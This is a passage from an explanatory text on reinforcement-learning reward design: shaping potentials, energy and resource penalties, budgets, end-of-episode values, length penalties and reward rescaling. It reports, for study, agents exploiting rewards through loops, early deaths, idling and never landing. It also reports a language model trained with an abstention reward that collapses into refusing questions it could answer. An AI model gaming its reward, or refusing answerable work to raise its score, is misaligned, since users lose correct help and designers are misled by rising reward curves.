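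The results were less reliable when each step gave a reward of −1. Matching the potential to a starting estimate of zero then requires b = 1, which lowers Φ by 20 in every non-terminal state, so ending an episode can bring a large positive reward. Müller and Kudenko also set Φ to zero at the time limit, and in some runs the learner got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. Other runs converged very quickly. A learner that kept the usual potential at the time limit would not have received that large reward for running out of time.

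They also tested the shift with neural networks, running each setting ten times. In Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart and receives 1 per step, learning was faster than without shaping for every b at or below zero, while a positive b ruined performance. In Mountain Car, the learner drives an underpowered car that must build up speed to climb a hill, and receives −1 per step. Potentials based on speed worked reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 was better. These results fit the formula, though a neural network's starting estimates vary from state to state and change before the learner has visited every state.

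There is a further difficulty when each step changes the potential only slightly. For a positive Φ, a step towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than

Φ(current state) × (1 − γ)/γ

At Φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.008, which the corridor's steps of 0.1 easily exceed. If the designer divided the corridor into 1,000 cells and kept the same γ, each step right would raise Φ by only 0.001. At Φ = 0.8, a step right would then give −0.007 and a step left −0.009. Stepping right would still be better, but a learner whose estimates started at zero would at first lower them for both steps. Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward is the same everywhere.

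### Changing potentials and correcting other bonuses

Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed. Many current methods, however, revise their estimates of progress during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that vary with time. The sum of shaping rewards still telescopes if the learner loses the same potential on leaving a state as it gained on arriving there, but shaping is no longer equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates.

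Adamczyk and colleagues use a potential that changes during training and needs no knowledge of the task. Since V* is unknown, the potential is the learner's current estimate of it multiplied by a scale η. For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, they prove that training converges and keeps the right order of actions if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

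They then tested scales from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Shaping improved the median score across games, and a scale of about 2 worked best. The theorem does not explain this improvement, because that scale is far above the range the theorem covers. Their game-by-game comparison favours shaping, because it compares the unshaped learner with the best of six scales for each game.

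Some bonuses have no natural potential at all. Random Network Distillation rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before. Researchers often test it on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which agents rarely score without such help. But agents trained with the bonus also tend to seek out danger. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried several ways of keeping the bonus without changing the best policy:

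- Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of the episode preserves the best policy in theory, but the subtraction must make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored.
- Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still significantly worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected.
- Fading the bonus out by the middle of training gave good early results. Scores then fell rapidly as the bonus neared zero, and they did not recover.

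The reward-shaping method ADOPS estimates the value of the task reward and the value of the bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus. If an action is as good or better on task reward but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs, but only the version that phases in the correction as the value estimates improve was significantly better (p = 0.038).

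ADOPS can preserve the best policy with bonuses that no potential could produce. This is consistent with the converse proved in 1999, which concerns a fixed bonus that must preserve the best policy in every environment and for every reward. ADOPS adjusts its bonus to the values in the task at hand, but its guarantee depends on accurate value estimates and on the assumption that training settles only on policies that no small change would improve.

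### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how fast a learner will find it or what the learner will do in the meantime. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, studied this gap in 160 training runs on two small navigation tasks. In both, an agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid, including the border, from one corner to the opposite one. A line with a single opening blocks the way. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, where stepping into it ends the episode without reward. The map changes every episode, and reaching the goal earns up to 1, with less for slower routes.

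The agents learned with PPO for 3 million steps. They had no memory and saw only the squares near them, in a window of either seven by seven or five by five. Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied the reward and kept the other settings the same. They compared the goal reward alone with two potentials:

- the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by its value at the start and made negative
- the length of the shortest path around walls and lava, scaled in the same way

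Both potentials start at −1 and rise towards zero. The program calculated them from the full map, which the agents could not see. Another version rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalise increases, so its rewards did not telescope. The table gives the average success rate over all of training and, in brackets, how many of ten runs never learned the task.

| Task and view | Goal reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus for approaching |
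|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | Not tested |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava, though its advantage over the goal reward alone was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Agents trained on the goal reward alone soon learned to avoid the lava, but many then failed to find the opening. In five such runs, the agent had not crossed the barrier in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest path leads through the opening, so this potential rewarded the agent for approaching it. The straight line to the goal can lead into the barrier, much as the distance reward did for the racing drones, and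 the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit.

With a wall, the goal reward worked well, and neither potential improved on it. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had expected shaping to help more when agents could see less, but found no evidence that it did. They used a single PPO configuration and did not tune it for each reward.

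#### Early deaths

Shaping also made agents more likely to die early in training. With the larger view, agents died in 22.5% of episodes during the first 500,000 steps when trained on the goal reward alone, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the cause, which is the rule that Φ must be zero in terminal states. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential rises to zero and the agent earns 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards come to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the task reward still makes the goal the better ending. If the agent's value estimates already accounted for the potential, the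 0.5 would not change them, but an untrained agent's estimates do not, so the 0.5 reinforces stepping into lava.

Lowering the potential of squares next to lava did not solve the problem. Agents with this extra term died in 56.3% of early episodes and learned no faster. The only opening is in the same line as the lava, so the term also penalised going through it. It also made the last step into the lava more rewarding, because the agent took that step from a square with a lower potential. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy is unchanged, so a designer cannot rely on it to keep the learner safe during training.

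#### A bonus that does not telescope

All 20 runs with the simple bonus for approaching the goal failed. Once trained, these agents went round in loops in almost every episode. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever with γ = 0.99, that is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth about 1.7, including the bonuses on the way. The straight-line potential used the same distances but also penalised agents for moving away, which allowed most of them to learn.

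#### Loops that the theorem does not explain

Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, the wall and the smaller view also ended in loops, and their agents never learned the task. This happened even though the potential met the theorem's conditions, apart from a small error at the time limit. All ten runs with only the goal reward succeeded.

One possible cause of the failures was a small reward for standing still. When Φ is negative, an agent that stays where it is receives (γ − 1)Φ, which is positive. At the start, where Φ is −1, this is 0.01 per step. The discounted total over an episode still barely depends on the agent's actions, but PPO learns from shorter stretches of experience, and without discounting the small rewards add up. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14.

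To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, so that standing still was penalised rather than rewarded. Two of ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before. The shift also made the shaping reward for the final step into the goal strongly negative. After 500,000 steps, half of the runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes.

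The reward for standing still therefore cannot be the whole cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, but tested neither. With shaping, the agent must learn the values V − Φ instead of V, and Φ depends on the agent's position on a map that it mostly cannot see. Running normalisation of the rewards may also have changed the scale of the shaping during training.

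## Rewards that price energy, time and other limited resources

Robots run on batteries, heating costs money, and long answers from a language model use computing time. When a task uses up something scarce, designers often subtract its cost from the reward:

reward = task value − λ × resource used

Unlike potential-based shaping, this term is meant to change the best policy. The weight λ sets how much task reward each unit of the resource is worth. If success is worth 1 and λ is 0.01 per joule, the learner should use up to 100 joules for a guaranteed success, but no more than 50 for a 50% chance of success.

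### What a price buys

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. The reward at each step was

−energy − w × degrees outside the comfort range

Here w weights discomfort, so a low w makes energy use matter relatively more. Energy is scaled so that 1 stands for about 96 kWh a day in this house. With w = 0.1, the controller should therefore use up to 9.6 kWh a day to bring the house one degree closer to the comfort range.

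At the lowest of the twelve weights tested, the best policy was not to heat at all. This led to 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort per two-week test, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort range. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that, the learners could still reduce discomfort, but each kelvin-hour avoided took far more energy. Readers therefore learn little from "w = 0.3" unless the designer also says where it lies in the range of weights.

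A reward formula can also imply a trade-off that is easy to overlook. In a job-scheduling problem in *Breaking the Grid* (2026), each finished job adds 2 to the reward and subtracts 1 plus the machine's wear, which starts at 1. The net reward for a job is therefore 0 at first, and −1 if wear rises to 2. Wear falls when a machine runs below half its capacity, so the reward favours leaving machines partly idle until their wear falls. This may be sensible maintenance, but 2 is too low a reward for finishing a job if customers are waiting for it.

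A large energy penalty can make a walking robot avoid difficult ground. *LoComposition* (2026) varied the weight of this penalty for a four-legged robot. Higher weights reduced the energy used per distance travelled, but also made the robot less likely to use the energy needed to cross hard terrain. The chosen weight, 0.008, was the highest tested that preserved most of the robot's ability to cross such terrain.

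### The idling trap

A price can be right for a skilled learner and still stop a beginner from learning. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 0.05 in energy and success pays 1. A skilled policy that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.85 per attempt. A beginner that succeeds 2% of the time earns

0.02 × 1 − 0.05 = −0.03

Doing nothing earns a reward of 0, so the beginner does better by not trying. Attempts earn more than 0 on average only when the success rate exceeds 5%, and a learner that has stopped trying will not reach that rate.

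The difficulty comes from combining a dense cost with a sparse benefit. The learner pays on every attempt but needs 50 attempts on average for one success. After 20 attempts, two learners in three have spent 1 on energy and earned nothing. If the learner attempts the task with probability q and succeeds with probability p, its expected return is

q × (p − 0.05)

While p is below 0.05, lowering q raises the return. Raising p also raises the return, but at a rate proportional to q, so the incentive to become more skilled weakens as the learner tries less often.

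Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, tested exploration in a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each step subtracts 0.1a², where a is the acceleration. A car that reaches the goal in 100 steps therefore loses at most 10, but a car that never reaches it does best by not accelerating. A search that ignored the reward and tried varied behaviour found the goal after about 3,800 steps on average. DDPG, a value-based method for continuous actions, found it within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and in 42% when it added noise to its network instead.

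Colas and colleagues argue that the energy penalty drives the policy in the wrong direction before it has found the goal. The two kinds of search also explore differently, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) reports a similar result on a task where the learner had to swing up a hanging pole, with a small penalty for each push. A deep Q-network with occasional random actions learned to stay motionless. A method that explores more persistently learned the swing with the same network and reward, so the task was learnable despite the penalty.

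#### Learners that already know how

A learner that has been succeeding can also fall into this trap. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidders in a series of five auctions. Any bid above 5 won. The bidder paid its bid immediately but received the value of its purchases only at the end of the series. Bids started at around 10, so the bidder won at first and could improve by bidding less. But if an update pushed its bids below 5, it lost every auction, paid nothing and received nothing.

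With one setting of an actor-critic learner (a policy-gradient learner that also estimates values), all three runs improved substantially, then fell to nearly zero reward and stayed there. Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in every run, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one collapse, the learner's value estimates were so wrong that they reversed the ranking of winning and losing bids.

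The same problem can arise in language models when a wrong answer is penalised more than a refusal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% for λ = 4.5.

Suppose 40% of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and the rest are hard, with a 10% chance. With λ = 4.5, the average reward per question is 0.29 for answering only the easy ones, 0 for refusing everything, and about −2.1 for answering everything. A model that starts by answering everything can quickly raise its average reward by answering less often overall, before it has learned to tell easy questions from hard ones.

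Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on such a mixture. In all three runs, its median probability of answering questions it could answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed high when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the collapse. During the collapse, the average reward rose towards zero, so a designer looking only at the reward curve would have seen an improvement.

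Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which answered nearly everything. The penalty did not help, because its effect on the decision to answer weakens along with the reward signal as refusal becomes nearly certain. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed equally fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, in a single run.

### Ways out of the trap

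One remedy is to introduce the penalty gradually. If attempts carry no penalty at first, the beginner in the example has an expected reward of 0.02 per attempt, so continuing is better than stopping. The designer can also start with a small penalty, as long as it is below 0.02. The learner must be succeeding more than 5% of the time by the time the full penalty of 0.05 applies.

Designers of walking robots use this method because penalties for effort and rough movement can lead a robot to stand still. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) multiplied these penalties by a factor that rose to 1 during training, with a starting value chosen to keep the robot moving. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) started the factor at zero after its robot had learned not to move. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) trained an electric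 vehicle to follow a path, with the energy weight set to zero in the first four phases of training and to 0.3 in the fifth.

*Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) tested the effect of adding an energy penalty after initial training. Five runs started from the same policy, trained without the penalty, and continued with penalty weights from 0 to 8. The average energy used to climb one step was 740 joules without the penalty and 505 with the largest weight. The comparison used only episodes with the same number of steps climbed. Any study of an energy penalty needs a similar check, because a robot that does less of the task can otherwise look more efficient.

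Habits learned under an early reward can be hard to undo, however. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians did best in all scenarios but one when training began with a simple penalty for speeding and later switched to an energy-based reward. In the exception, which involved a passing car, pedestrians trained with the speeding penalty learned to hurry across in front of the car, while those trained with the energy reward from the start waited or walked behind it. Switching to the energy reward later did not reliably get the first group to do the same.

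#### Paying for progress

The designer can also reward partial success. If the beginner gets halfway on 20% of its attempts and receives 0.3 each time, the expected return of an attempt rises by 0.06, from −0.03 to 0.03. The beginner now has a reason to try, although it may also have a reason to stop halfway if the penalties for the second half are large.

A potential-based version of this bonus would not make the attempt worthwhile, because such shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, as the previous section showed. If the attempt fails and the episode ends, the 0.3 is subtracted again, and the expected return is still −0.03. The shaping can help only indirectly, by helping the learner learn how to succeed before it stops making attempts.

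In Mountain Car, *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) used a penalty ten times as large as the one Colas and colleagues used, and a potential that was higher when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving. Accelerating this way helps the car build up speed, but with one form of this shaping it reached the goal in only 40% of trials.

#### Limits and conditional costs

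Instead of penalising energy use, a designer can set a hard limit on it. If the beginner can make 20 attempts without penalty, it has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once and no incentive to attempt less. But it also has no incentive to save energy within the limit.

The designer can instead penalise energy use only when the task succeeds. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Forestry Crane Manipulator* (2021), a simulated crane received a reward for securing a log, and the reward was smaller the more energy it had used. Failed attempts received no penalty. In the example, this scheme would give a reward of 0.95 for success and 0 for failure, so even the beginner's expected reward would be positive, at 0.019. The drawback is that energy wasted in failed attempts would not be penalised.

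Che and colleagues trained language models without the option of refusing to answer, and rewarded them for both correct answers and accurate estimates of their own confidence. The models declined to answer only after training, when their confidence was below a threshold. With the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence estimates came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

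### A fixed price or an adjustable one

Choosing λ is easier if the designer knows how much of the resource is available. The designer can then set a budget and let the training program find the price. The program maximises

task return − λ × (resource used − budget)

and updates λ as it goes:

λ ← λ + η × (resource used − budget)

In the Lagrangian method, the penalty per unit of resource use is a multiplier, λ, which rises when the learner exceeds its budget and falls when it uses less. The step size η controls how fast λ changes, and the program keeps λ between zero and a cap.

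*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a multiplier in place of a fixed energy weight, so that the weight could differ for each vehicle and task. *ECO* (2026) did the same for a walking humanoid, replacing separate penalties for joint speed and torque. Its multipliers started at zero, which also introduces the penalty gradually.

An energy budget gives some protection from the idling trap. A learner that does nothing is under budget, so the energy penalty falls. Once the penalty for an attempt drops below 0.02 in the example, even the beginner gains by trying. This works only if the learner still makes occasional attempts, which let it discover that trying has become worthwhile.

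#### When a fixed price is enough

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared the two approaches in simulated commercial buildings. The controller had to keep every room within its comfort range while limiting energy costs and carbon emissions. They first used a planner that predicts each action's effect with a model of the building, which avoids the difficulties of learning.

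The result depended on whether the penalty for discomfort was above the shadow price, which is how much it costs to meet a requirement slightly better. If the penalty is higher, the planner meets the requirement just as it would under a hard constraint. If it is lower, the planner saves money by letting the rooms get uncomfortable. On the training buildings, a penalty of 10,000 watts per degree matched the hard constraint. A penalty of 3,000 saved 3% in energy and carbon but made discomfort six times worse, and at 1,000 the planner practically abandoned comfort.

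The right penalty for one building can be too low for another. On 48 new buildings, the overall score with a penalty of 10,000 was 3.9% worse than with the hard constraint, and with 3,000 it was almost five times as bad. A much larger penalty would have been safe everywhere, but only by acting as a hard constraint, which designers don't always want. When Chen and colleagues rescored the results with comfort valued below its shadow price, the best fixed penalty beat the constraint by up to 28%.

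#### When the learner cannot use the price

They then trained three versions of PPO. The first had a fixed penalty for discomfort, and the second had an adjustable multiplier. The third used projection, which replaces any action that a model predicts will make a room uncomfortable with the nearest acceptable one. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths, including discomfort, energy and carbon.

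| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adjustable multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 61.4 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 28.0 | 57.2 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, but its energy and carbon costs later rose for reasons Chen and colleagues could not identify. The learner with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement, even though the penalty was about four times the shadow price estimated on the training buildings. They suspect that the signal was too weak because all rooms shared a single reward, so each room's discomfort had little effect on it. The multiplier amplified that signal as it rose from 1 to 50 in one long run and 61 in the other. There were only two long runs per method, but they suggest that a penalty can be too small for a learner to learn from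 even when the best policy under that penalty would meet the requirement.

#### A budget that nobody can meet

An adjustable multiplier needs a budget that the learner can meet. In the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues set the discomfort budget to zero. Some episodes began outside the comfort range, and the house had no cooling, so no policy could avoid discomfort altogether. The multiplier could therefore only rise, and in all ten runs it ended at its cap of 100.

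The multiplier, which was meant to adjust, had become fixed at 50 times the largest weight in the main comparison. With Soft Actor-Critic, the multiplier version used 33% more energy than the version with a weight of 2 and had 43% less discomfort. With DDPG, it used 30% more energy but had only 11% less discomfort. Allowing a little discomfort would let the multiplier settle, but the designer would then have to decide how much is acceptable.

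### What is left at the end

A reward that prices a resource correctly at every step can still lead to bad decisions at the end of an episode. Suppose each episode is one simulated day, and a home battery holds 10 kWh in the last hour. Selling the energy now earns €0.05 per kWh, while selling it tomorrow evening would earn €0.30. The best policy for the episode is to sell everything now for €0.50 instead of keeping it to sell for €3.00, because the return excludes rewards after the last step.

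This is well known in energy system planning. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) describes "end effects", which make a model's choices more short-sighted as it approaches the end of its horizon. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) points out that a planner with a fixed number of stages will empty its storage, because energy left after the last stage has no value in the plan.

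The remedy is to add a value for whatever is left:

return = sum of rewards + value of the final level

If each kWh left at the end of the period is worth v, the controller sells in the last hour only when the price is above v. *Optimal Charging of an Electric Vehicle using a Markov Decision Process* (2013) sets v to the average price over the period. The last price would be a worse forecast, and the highest price would probably overvalue the energy, because a battery cannot sell all its energy at the moment the price peaks. If the average is €0.15, the 10 kWh left in the home battery at the end of the day are worth €1.50, so the controller keeps them.

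Other designs value the final level differently. *A Monotone Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach* (2021) adds the revenue a battery-swapping station could earn from its remaining full batteries, which may overstate their value if few customers are expected. The study of long-duration storage penalises any difference between the final and initial levels, but warns that such a target only roughly approximates the value of stored energy. For battery-powered sensors, *Active management of battery degradation in wireless sensor network* (2025) rewards the learner for an active sensor only if the sensor's charge is above a reserve, so the learner gains nothing by draining it further.

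A final value is meant to change the best policy, because the battery will still be needed after the episode. A shaping potential, by contrast, must be zero in terminal states to keep the best policy unchanged. Bootstrapping at the time limit is similar to using a final value, because the learner adds its own estimate of the final state's value.

A designer can also make the episode longer and check whether the ending still affects early decisions. *How long is long enough?* (2024) gives a test for storage problems. The planner solves the problem twice, once with the lowest reachable final storage level and once with the highest. If both solutions have the same storage level at the end of the early period of interest, the horizon is long enough for the decisions in that period.

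#### Deadlines

Vehicle charging has a real deadline, since the driver needs the energy on departure. In *Forecasting what Matters* (2026), the learner pays for electricity at each step, and if the car leaves without a full battery, it also pays

fixed cost + λ × (missing energy)²

The squared term penalises a shortage of 10 kWh 100 times as much as a shortage of 1 kWh. The fixed penalty keeps the total penalty for small shortages from being close to zero.

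Here again, the cost is dense and the benefit comes late. *Agent-Based Decentralized Energy Management of EV Charging Station with Solar Photovoltaics* (2025) addresses this by calculating the average power needed to finish charging on time. When that power exceeds a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum, the learner loses reward for charging more slowly than necessary. Below the threshold, it can wait for cheaper electricity.

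For electric buses, *Electric Bus Charging Schedules Relying on Real Data-Driven Targets* (2025) found that the penalty for running out of energy worked best at about five to ten times the charging cost of a step. A smaller penalty risked empty batteries, and a larger one made the policy overcautious. With a penalty of ten times the charging cost, an extra step of charging is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of running out by more than ten percentage points. The penalty must also outweigh the later costs that the learner avoids by ending the episode, as with the pit in the corridor.

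Discounting can unintentionally encourage an agent to delay effort, because later penalties carry less weight. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away has only 37% of its full weight. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a legged robot for being near its target in the final part of an episode, and the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. A small penalty for standing still far from the target counteracted this.

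### Length penalties for language models

The computing time a language model uses to answer is proportional to the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models on competition mathematics with two rewards. Models earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

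The obvious fix is to give the length reward less weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of responses over the limit. On AIME, the hardest of their benchmarks, that share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

One possible reason is that the length reward can outweigh the gain in accuracy from a longer response. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem within the limit and a 40% chance with a longer response. If a correct answer earns 1 and staying within the limit earns another 0.5, the short response earns 0.6 on average and the long one 0.4. The short response earns more whenever the length reward is above 0.3, the difference in accuracy.

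Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. In the example, even with a weight of 1, the short response now earns 0.2 and the long one still earns 0.4. The table gives their results on AIME with two training methods, GRPO and GDPO. GRPO adds the rewards before comparing responses to the same problem, while GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, as a later section explains.

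| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward made the model more accurate than before training, and far fewer of its responses were too long. GRPO benefited less. Its accuracy rose on AIME, fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks and did not change on the remaining one. The condition also made the weight more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

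The conditional reward has the same weakness as the crane's energy reward, since it gives no reason to save effort on failures. On a problem that the model never solves, a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens receives the same reward as one of 800.

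## Rescaling rewards to a fixed range

After setting the relative weights of progress, success and energy, a designer still has to choose an overall scale. The reward for success could be 1 or 1,000, and many designers convert their rewards to a standard range such as 0 to 1. Some conversions leave the best policy unchanged, but others change the task.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose the designer replaces every reward r with cr + b, where c is positive. If b is zero, every return is multiplied by c, so policies keep their ranking whether or not episodes vary in length. This property is called scale invariance. Adding a constant is safe only if the learner cannot influence how long an episode lasts, as the section on per-step rewards explained. Dividing all rewards by 200 is therefore always safe in theory, but raising them all so that the lowest becomes zero may not be.

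### Why scale still affects learning

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can change how an agent learns it. A value network learns by reducing the gap between its output and a target, and larger rewards produce larger targets. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out how this affects ordinary gradient descent. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets. Updates to earlier layers depend on both the error and the last layer's weights. Both grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples these updates.

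Multiplying rewards by 100 can make value updates 10,000 times as large, but policy updates only 100 times as large, because the policy gradient depends on the advantage, which grows in proportion to the rewards. Optimisers such as Adam cancel much of this increase by dividing each update by a measure of its recent size. However, the value network must still learn to produce outputs 100 times as large, which takes more updates.

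Scale also matters when the learner receives a bonus for exploring. Soft Actor-Critic adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. Multiplying the rewards by ten with α fixed has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten. *POISE* (2026) therefore scales α along with the rewards in its analysis of Soft Actor-Critic.

Suppose an agent makes one choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with α = 1. The best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. With rewards ten times as large, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and with rewards a tenth as large, 52% of the time. Some versions of the algorithm adjust α to keep the entropy near a target, which can compensate for a change of scale.

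In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiplied rewards by a factor that rose by 2% every 100,000 steps, and scored the agents on the original rewards. Over 10 million steps on 30 Atari games, the factor reached about 7, and the average score relative to human players rose from 219.5 to 244.8. On eight simulated robot tasks, increases of 1% to 5% helped overall, but 10% gave worse results than no increase.

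These results do not isolate the effect of scale, because the learner's memory kept old rewards at their old scale, which gave recent experience more influence. In a small grid with a low reward that was easy to reach and a high reward that was harder to reach, fast reward inflation also made learners more likely to settle for the low reward.

### Ways to fit rewards into a range

Min–max scaling uses the lowest possible reward L and the highest possible reward U:

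r′ = (r − L)/(U − L)

Clipping to [−1, 1] replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Smooth squashing compresses large rewards gradually. Two common choices are

r′ = tanh(r/s)

r′ = symlog(r) = sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|)

The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, and the designer chooses s, which sets where the compression begins. Symlog has no upper limit but grows very slowly. The table shows the results of these mappings, with s = 100, for three rewards in a task where rewards range from −50 to 200.

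| Mapping | Reward of 0 | Reward of 10 | Reward of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by 200 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Min–max scaling | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| symlog | 0 | 2.40 | 5.30 |

Of the three methods, only dividing rewards by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies in every task. Min–max scaling preserves the order of the rewards and the relative gaps between them, but it shifts zero, so a step that earned 0 might now earn 0.2. Clipping preserves the sign of each reward and leaves rewards between −1 and 1 unchanged.

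Squashing preserves the order of individual rewards and leaves zero unchanged, but it can change the order of their sums. Twenty rewards of 10 have the same total as one reward of 200, but after symlog the twenty add up to 48 and the single reward is 5.3. Squashing also makes the learner cautious. An even chance of 200 or nothing averages 100, which is more than a certain 50, but after symlog the gamble averages 2.65 and the certain reward is 3.93.

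#### Rewards built to fit

Designers can also write rewards that lie in a fixed range from the start. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, and episodes last 1,000 steps. Returns on these tasks therefore lie between 0 and 1,000, which makes results easy to compare across tasks.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe a similar approach for Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each condition, such as having the gripper close to the object, gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the arm has met it. One way to combine two scores a and b is

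ab/(a + b − ab)

If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition that the arm has already met no longer affects the reward. If a and b are both 0.5, the result is 0.33. The designers then multiplied the result by ten, because PPO learned significantly better with a maximum of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1.

### Hovering beside the goal

Suppose a drone has to reach a landing pad up to 10 metres away. On each step it receives a reward of −d/10, where d is its distance from the pad in metres, so rewards lie between −1 and 0. The episode ends when it lands. With γ = 0.99, hovering one metre from the pad forever gives a return of −10, while landing on the next step gives 0, so the drone should land.

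Min–max scaling adds 1 to each of these rewards. Hovering at one metre now pays 0.9 per step, which is worth

0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90

Rescaling preserved the order of the rewards, so landing, with a reward of 1, still earns more than any other single step. But landing also ends the episode, and the agent can now collect more reward in total by continuing to fly, so the best policy is never to land.

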